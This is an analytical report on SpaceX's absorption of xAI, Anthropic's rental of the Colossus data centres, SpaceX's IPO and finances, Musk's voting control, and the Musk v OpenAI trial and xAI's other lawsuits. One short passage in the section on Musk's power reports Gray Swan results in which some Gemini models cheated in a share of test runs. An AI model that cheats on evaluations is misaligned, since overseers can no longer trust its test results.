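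The best case for the deal rests mainly on data centres on the ground, not in orbit. xAI was good at building them quickly, and they could be valuable even if few people used Grok. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* cites an earlier draft in which SpaceX put the cost of two clusters at its second Memphis site, Colossus II, at $2.7m per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Morningstar calculated that rent from a single customer could repay SpaceX's spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. That calculation cannot cover the full cost, because the AI unit spent $20.4bn on capital projects between January 2025 and March 2026, more than 16 months of that customer's rent. But a company that can build this cheaply has something to sell, and SpaceX could raise more money for building than xAI could alone.

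### Anthropic moves in

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, including at Colossus, the Memphis supercomputer that xAI had built to train Grok. Fortune (2026) reported that Colossus contained about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and that Grok had not used all of its capacity. The magazine quoted an estimate that Grok earned less than $1bn a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40bn.

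Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "evil". According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), the deal helped him by turning idle machines into revenue before SpaceX sold shares to the public and by strengthening a competitor of Sam Altman's. Anthropic needed the capacity because its usage was growing faster than its supply of chips.

Under the terms in SpaceX's listing documents, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25bn a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months. That comes to nearly $45bn over three years. But either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75bn at any time.

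The Economist had described xAI as desperately short of computing power, yet by May xAI had more than it could use. The newspaper was right that Grok earned very little, but it did not foresee that a weak product would leave xAI with spare machines for a more successful lab to rent.

### The listing and the first profit

SpaceX raised $75bn in its IPO on 11 June, selling shares at $135 each, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). The previous record, set by the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019, was $29.4bn. By the end of the next day SpaceX was worth $2.2trn, and The Economist's *The value of SpaceX rockets on its stock-market debut* (2026) called Musk the world's first trillionaire.

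The listing documents largely confirmed what The Economist had written about subsidies. The AI unit's losses rose from $1.56bn in 2024 to $6.36bn in 2025, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, and the combined company went from a $791m profit to a $4.94bn loss. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* concluded that Starlink was "effectively subsidizing" xAI. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that SpaceX's cash fell by almost $9bn in the first three months of 2026, to $15.85bn, and that its debt reached $29.1bn. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) found that the social network X and xAI together earned $818m that quarter, about a third less than Twitter alone had earned just before Musk bought it.

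*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported an operating profit of $2.79bn for the third quarter. The AI unit, which SpaceX had renamed Super Intelligence, made $7.56bn in revenue, more than Starlink. *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the unit's capital spending at $16.44bn.

| AI unit, including X | Revenue | Capital spending | Spending per $1 of revenue |
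|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2bn | $12.7bn | $4.00 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8bn | $7.7bn | $9.40 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6bn | $16.4bn | $2.20 |

The unit has improved a lot, but it still spends more than twice what it takes in. Capital spending reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation, so a company can report a profit while using up cash. SpaceX as a whole spent $19.6bn on capital projects in the quarter, against revenue of $14.6bn. It could afford this because of the listing, and it held $51.3bn in cash at the end of September, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Forecasts cited by Gerut show SpaceX's debt reaching $350bn in 2029.

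Much of the new revenue also depends on one customer. If Anthropic paid its full fee throughout the third quarter, it supplied $3.75bn, or half of the AI unit's total. Google also rents capacity. SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor, an AI coding start-up, for $60bn. The analyst Craig Moffett argued, according to EconoTimes, that spending on this scale needs customers outside the technology industry, and SpaceX did not say in its filing whether it had any. The Pentagon may become one. It was in talks to rent billions of dollars' worth of capacity, Fortune (2026) reported in July. The same article reported that Meta was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic, which would give SpaceX's biggest computing customer another supplier.

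The Economist's doubts about circular investments look more justified than they did in February, because Google now owns shares in SpaceX, is one of its customers and part-owns its largest AI customer. The Economist's doubts about cash were right for the first months after the merger and are only partly out of date. Its doubt about data centres in orbit still stands, since the contract that did most to turn the AI unit around is for data centres on the ground.

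It is harder to judge whether the merger itself made sense. xAI could have rented Colossus to Anthropic without belonging to SpaceX, so the rent doesn't show that the two companies should have merged. The merger did give xAI access to the $75bn that public investors paid in, and xAI might have struggled to raise anything similar with Grok as its main product. The deal was plainly good for xAI's owners. SpaceX's older shareholders gave up a fifth of their company for a business that has since found a large source of revenue, and they are still paying the cost.

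David Trainer of New Constructs, a research firm, calculated that to justify a value of $1.75trn, roughly its worth at the listing price, SpaceX would need yearly sales of at least $1.1trn by 2035. Its 2025 sales were about one fifty-ninth of that. Fortune (2026) estimated that the first day's rise in the share price increased the required sales to almost $1.5trn. Before the listing, the reprint of The Economist's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions* carried a warning that such valuations "won't get a free pass" from the stock market. SpaceX's shares still rose at first, but by October the price was about $146, only 8% above where it started, judging by Gerut's costing of Musk's plan to give every American child a share.

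Grok has become a small part of the business Musk founded to build it. PitchBook's *SpaceX Update* (2026) forecast $16.3bn of revenue from AI infrastructure in 2026 and attributed the growth to the deals with Anthropic and Google. In May SpaceX said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, but the version in Gray Swan's December results was still Grok 4.7.

### Musk's power

In 2026 The Economist tried to measure the power of AI's leaders in *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*, which compares Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta with earlier American tycoons. It picked five people from each of 11 waves of technology, from railways to the internet, and scored them on their companies' peak revenue, workforce and market value, on their personal wealth and on how firmly they controlled the business. To compare different eras,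 it scaled the figures to the GDP or population of the time.

Henry Ford came first. John D. Rockefeller was richer, with a fortune equal to about 1.5% of American GDP, but Ford employed about 0.15% of the population in 1925 and his family owned the whole company. Musk came eighth, mostly because of Tesla and SpaceX, and Zuckerberg came 11th because of social media. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were in the bottom half. Their labs employ few people, and none of the three controls his company as Ford did.

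The Economist calls the ranking its "best estimate", because the old data are poor and the score for control is subjective. A bigger problem is the weight it gives to employment, which counts against AI labs even though they may become powerful by doing a lot of work with few people. The article also compares finished careers with unfinished ones, though it acknowledges that AI is still in its infancy. Its treatment of Musk as mainly a maker of cars and rockets has dated quickly, since AI brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

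Musk also has control that the other AI bosses lack. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. SpaceX has two classes of shares. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and in October they made up 39% of all shares and 87% of the votes. Class B holders also elect most of the board.

Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of technology books, attacked this arrangement in *How Elon Musk used capitalism to build a corporate empire*, a guest essay for The Economist in July 2026. Writers such as Montesquieu once hoped that commerce would restrain rulers, because a prince who depended on trade would suffer if he behaved badly. O'Reilly argues that Musk has reversed this by using the stock market to raise enormous sums while denying investors any say. Only holders of the class of shares Musk controls can remove him, and buyers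 of ordinary shares give up the right to a jury trial and to class actions. O'Reilly puts Musk's share of the votes at "roughly 85 per cent", slightly above the prospectus figure.

O'Reilly is right about the structure but overstates Musk's freedom when he says Musk is not trying to maximise shareholder value. Musk rented machines built for Grok to a competitor he had called evil, apparently in part because SpaceX needed the revenue before its listing. O'Reilly allows that the bond market might restrain Musk, and if SpaceX's debt grows as analysts expect, lenders could have more influence over him than shareholders do.

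O'Reilly also argues that a company's governance shapes its AI, so a model built under Musk will have different values from one built by people who answer to somebody. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions fit that claim well, but Gray Swan's results fit it less well because two models from the same owner, Google, behaved very differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

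## The court case: documents, trial and verdict

By the time SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, Musk had lost his main lawsuit against OpenAI. He first sued in a state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024 and withdrew that case in June. He sued again in federal court on 5 August, and the outcome later depended on that date. Fortune (2024) counted 14 alleged offences in the new suit, including fraud, racketeering and false advertising, up from four in the first.

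In November 2024 Musk amended the complaint, adding xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant and attacking the restructuring that OpenAI was then planning. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s OpenAI and Warren Clashes to Steer AI Governance’s Future* quotes his lawyers calling OpenAI a "market-paralyzing gorgon". The number of claims reached 26, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

In March 2025 the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, declined to stop the restructuring while the case was pending, but she chose some of the claims for an early trial. Local News Matters (2026) reported that she did so because she saw an important public interest in settling them quickly. The main one, the charitable trust claim, was that Musk's donations were tied to a charitable purpose which OpenAI's leaders betrayed. If the gifts had created a trust, she wrote, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs".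 Without a trust, Musk had no right to challenge the restructuring, according to Fortune (2025).

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the point without a trial, arguing that no trust existed and that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Part of the argument was about how Musk had given the money, first through a charity linked to Y Combinator and later through donor-advised funds, which legally own whatever a donor puts in and take only advice on where to send it. OpenAI could therefore argue that the money was no longer Musk's when it arrived.

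The judge rejected this in January 2026. According to the order on FindLaw, neither side had found a case in which an intermediary failed to pass the money on as Musk directed. She thought the evidence about the gifts was unclear, but Musk claimed to have made them on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a non-profit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she let the claim go ahead.

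In early April Musk changed his demands, asking that any damages go to OpenAI's charity instead of to him. He also wanted the court to undo the restructuring and force out Altman and Brockman, according to Fortune (2026). Days before jury selection he dropped his fraud claims, so he no longer had to prove that anyone had set out to deceive him. The remaining claims were the charitable trust claim and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to somebody else.

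### Schumpeter on the documents

Many emails, messages and diary entries from the case became public in January 2026. The Economist's Schumpeter column *Don’t be fooled. AI bosses are regular capitalists* (29 January 2026, misdated to April in some copies) used them to argue that AI bosses behave much like other bosses, however strangely they talk. In 2017 Sutskever thought he and Brockman might be having the "highest stakes conversation the world has seen". A year later, OpenAI cautioned its backers in a deal sheet that it could not tell what part money would play once AGI existed, even as it was gradually becoming a fairly normal business.

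Schumpeter gave four reasons for this, one of which was self-interest. While OpenAI was considering its future in 2017, Brockman wrote in his diary, "What will take me to $1bn?" Schumpeter thought Brockman should have asked what would take him to $134bn, the most that Musk was demanding when Schumpeter wrote. That was about 3,500 times the $38m Musk had donated. The figure was based on a $500bn valuation of OpenAI, of which more than a quarter belonged to the charity, and on Musk's claim to most of the charity's share.

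OpenAI and Anthropic have written vague duties to humanity into their founding documents, but Schumpeter expected these to become window dressing whenever they got in the way of beating a rival. The labs also need capital from investors who want returns. Cashflow targets had replaced safety as the industry's main preoccupation, and a stock-market listing would add to the pressure. Schumpeter also pointed to the history of corporate idealism. In the early 2020s many bosses promised to put the environment and society alongside profit, and some adopted the same public-benefit corporation form that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but little of that survived Donald Trump's return to office.

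The argument from capital is the strongest. SoftBank could halve its $40bn investment if OpenAI did not restructure in time, so funding did influence the company's legal form. There is also decent evidence that competition had an effect. Verfassungsblog's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), by the legal scholar Teodora Groza, lists OpenAI's fall from second to second-to-last among big AI companies in a Stanford index of transparency, its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and its decision in February 2026 to disband its alignment team. But Groza also mentions that OpenAI shelved an erotic mode for ChatGPT after objections from inside the company, which would be surprising if its commitments were only for show.

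The comparison with earlier corporate idealism is weaker because most of those promises were voluntary, and a new chief executive could drop them. OpenAI's charity appoints the directors of the PBC, and California's attorney-general has a written agreement about how the charity may use its powers. The charity may never use them against the business, and Groza sees little reason to think it will, but it could not give them up just because corporate idealism had gone out of fashion.

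Schumpeter ends by suggesting that if AI is a normal technology run by normal capitalists, the real danger is an ordinary cycle of hype, over-investment and crash. The documents support the claim that the capitalists are normal, but not that the technology is, because normal capitalists can also run an exceptional technology.

The column's bigger limitation as a guide to the lawsuit is that it is about motives, while the charitable trust claim was about property. Brockman could have kept or broken his promises to donors whether he wanted a billion dollars or cared only about humanity. We also can't tell from Musk's greed, if that is what it was, whether OpenAI misused his gifts. The diary does make Musk's story more believable, because it gives Brockman a reason to want a for-profit company, but the jury would also have had to find that Musk's donations carried binding terms.

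The jibe about $134bn was also out of date within ten weeks, when Musk asked that any award go to the charity. Until then, he had awkwardly been accusing people of looting a charity while asking for most of what it had left. The change does not show that he had become disinterested, because he was still running a competitor and an award that large would have hurt OpenAI's business whoever received it.

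### Two unloved billionaires

Jury selection began on 27 April 2026 in Oakland. The Economist's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman bring their rivalry to court* (2026), published in early May, covers the opening days, and much of it is about the spectacle. One prospective juror had called Musk a "world-class jerk" in a questionnaire, and few of the prospective jurors had heard of Altman. The judge told both men to curb their "propensity to use social media".

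The article summarises each side's case fairly. Musk's lawyers said that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" and enriched themselves with Microsoft's help. Musk said that everything changed in 2023, when Microsoft put $10bn into the for-profit arm and OpenAI began to operate for the good of Altman and his friends. He called this a "bait and switch". Lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a charity, that Musk complained only after it became valuable and he had founded xAI, and that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing.

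Musk testified that he had been a "fool" to fund OpenAI. During cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers concentrated on his admission that he had at first supported a for-profit arm. He was testy and called their questions "unfair" and "definitionally complex".

Like betting markets, The Economist thought a win for Musk was unlikely but possible, and it said a win could seriously hurt a company on which the AI boom depended. That seems right given the remedies he wanted. OpenAI was by then worth $852bn and preparing to sell shares to the public, and an order to undo the restructuring would have made it unclear what those shares represented. The article says less about what the charity may have lost. If there was a trust and OpenAI's leaders had broken it, the charity had lost something that belonged to the public.

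The article's subtitle raises the question of which of the two men the jury would trust. The deadline for suing, which gets one sentence near the end of the article's account of the defence's case, turned out to matter more. It also explains why Musk put so much weight on 2023, since a betrayal that year, unlike one in 2019, was recent enough to sue over in August 2024.

Most of the three-week trial took place after the article was published. Altman told the jury that the founders had not wanted AGI "under the control of any one person". OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Brockman disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth about $30bn, thirty times the sum in his diary. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. Musk was asked whether xAI had trained Grok on the outputs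 of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. He answered "Partly", and said this was common among AI companies.

### Too late

On 18 May the nine jurors found for OpenAI in less than two hours. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026). *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reported that the jurors found Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, exactly three years before he filed the federal suit. Both of his claims therefore came too late, and the case against Microsoft failed as a result.

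The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she adopted it the same day. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

Jurors don't give reasons, but they might have relied on the timing of the main events, which the table compares with the deadline.

| Event | Date | Before 5 August 2021? |
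|---|---|---|
| Altman sends Musk draft terms for the for-profit arm | August 2018 | Yes |
| OpenAI sets up the for-profit arm | March 2019 | Yes |
| Microsoft invests its first $1bn | July 2019 | Yes |
| OpenAI sells access to GPT-3 and keeps its workings secret | 2020 | Yes |
| Musk stops paying OpenAI's rent | September 2020 | Yes |
| Microsoft invests $10bn | January 2023 | No |
| OpenAI completes the restructuring | October 2025 | No |

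Musk said he had attached two terms to his money. By the end of 2020 it was public knowledge that OpenAI was not releasing its best model as open source and had a for-profit arm with a large outside investor. One of OpenAI's lawyers argued that any trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped contributing, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

The best reply is that Musk knew about the for-profit arm but not how much of the charity it had taken over. The judge had found no evidence that Altman told Musk how high the profit caps were or how much property had been transferred. A donor might reasonably tolerate a small commercial subsidiary and object years later, when it turned out to own nearly everything. The jury evidently thought Musk had known enough to object sooner.

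Both sides then made claims that the verdict did not support. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). He wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and "The only question is WHEN they did it!" No jury or judge had found that they stole anything. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as eWeek's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit After Jury Says He Sued ‘Too Late’* reported. He may well be right, but the jurors had decided only a question about dates, so their verdict did not address Musk's motives.

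Musk's word "technicality" also understates the purpose of deadlines. Between 2019 and 2024 investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI and thousands of people took jobs there, on the assumption that its structure was lawful. A donor who waits to see whether the company succeeds before objecting can badly hurt people who had no part in the original promise. However, the charity was supposed to benefit the public, which was not responsible for the delay.

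The law scholars Ian Murray and Alexandra Andhov make the narrower point that the verdict concerns "timing, not purpose". In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), they conclude that the courts have put off indefinitely the question of whether OpenAI serves humanity or its shareholders.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The verdict sets no such precedent, because it concerned one donor's delay and does not affect donors who sue promptly. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on an appeal yet.

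Musk's lawyers planned to rely on the continuing-violation doctrine, eWeek reported. The time limit for suing normally starts when the victim learns of the wrong. Under this doctrine, a series of connected wrongs can count as one continuing wrong, so later events can keep claims about earlier ones within the time limit. Musk would point to Microsoft's $10bn investment and to the restructuring. OpenAI can answer that these were later consequences of a decision he had known about since 2018. Appeals courts also tend to defer to findings of fact, such as what Musk knew in 2021, so he needs to show a legal error. Even if he won the appeal, he would probably get a new trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its charity.

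### Who could have sued instead

Scholars had doubted from the start that Musk was entitled to bring this case. A month after the first suit, an analysis in ProMarket (2024) called him "surely the wrong person" to bring it. Unhappy shareholders can sue a company's directors, but donors to a charity generally can't, because the money is no longer theirs once they have given it. Usually only the charity's other directors and the state attorney-general can enforce its purpose. In Fortune, Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School compared Musk to a parent who can't choose a grown child's career.

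MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers, in a brief filed during the trial, relied on a statute about soliciting donations. They argued that it lets donors sue a charity that asked them for money and then misused it. The judge had already allowed Musk to proceed despite the objection about intermediaries. Rose Chan Loui of UCLA, interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* after the March 2025 ruling, still thought standing was the main problem with the case. The jury's finding on timing made it unnecessary to resolve that question.

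The usual reason for keeping donors out of court is that the attorney-general will act for the public. ProMarket's analysis was too gloomy in its concern that nobody would, since the attorneys-general of Delaware and California both examined the restructuring and won concessions. Groza thought their approval was one reason Musk would lose, because a court in Oakland was unlikely to overrule them.

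But the two officials mostly negotiated over what the charity would own and control after October 2025. Musk's case concerned whether OpenAI's leaders had wronged the charity between 2019 and 2023, and California's attorney-general had declined to join it. Murray and Andhov take the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to police charities. Musk was especially poorly suited to the role because he had a rival company and a long paper trail, but few other donors could have paid for such a case.

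### xAI's own lawsuits

xAI had also sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through engineers it had hired away. On 15 June 2026, four weeks after the verdict, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco dismissed that case. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to take its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

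Lin dismissed xAI's case without trying the facts. She ruled that the company's allegations, even after one rewrite, did not plausibly describe OpenAI knowingly obtaining or using confidential information, and she did not let xAI amend them again, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. This was a heavier defeat than Musk's in one respect, because it concerned the substance of the complaint rather than its timing. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July.

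An antitrust suit in Texas has gone somewhat better. xAI and X accused Apple and OpenAI of breaking competition law when Apple built ChatGPT into its devices. On 14 September 2026, X and xAI, which now uses the name SpaceXAI in the case, announced that they had resolved their claims against Apple (Claims Journal, *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). They disclosed no terms and kept their claims against OpenAI (Constantin, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, 2026).

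OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the settlement. It argued that the terms might undermine xAI's remaining claims against it, as Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported. The suit challenges an agreement between Apple and OpenAI, and xAI had settled only with Apple. The judge refused the request within days, finding the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell whether Apple paid to end the case, gave Grok a place on its devices or conceded nothing.
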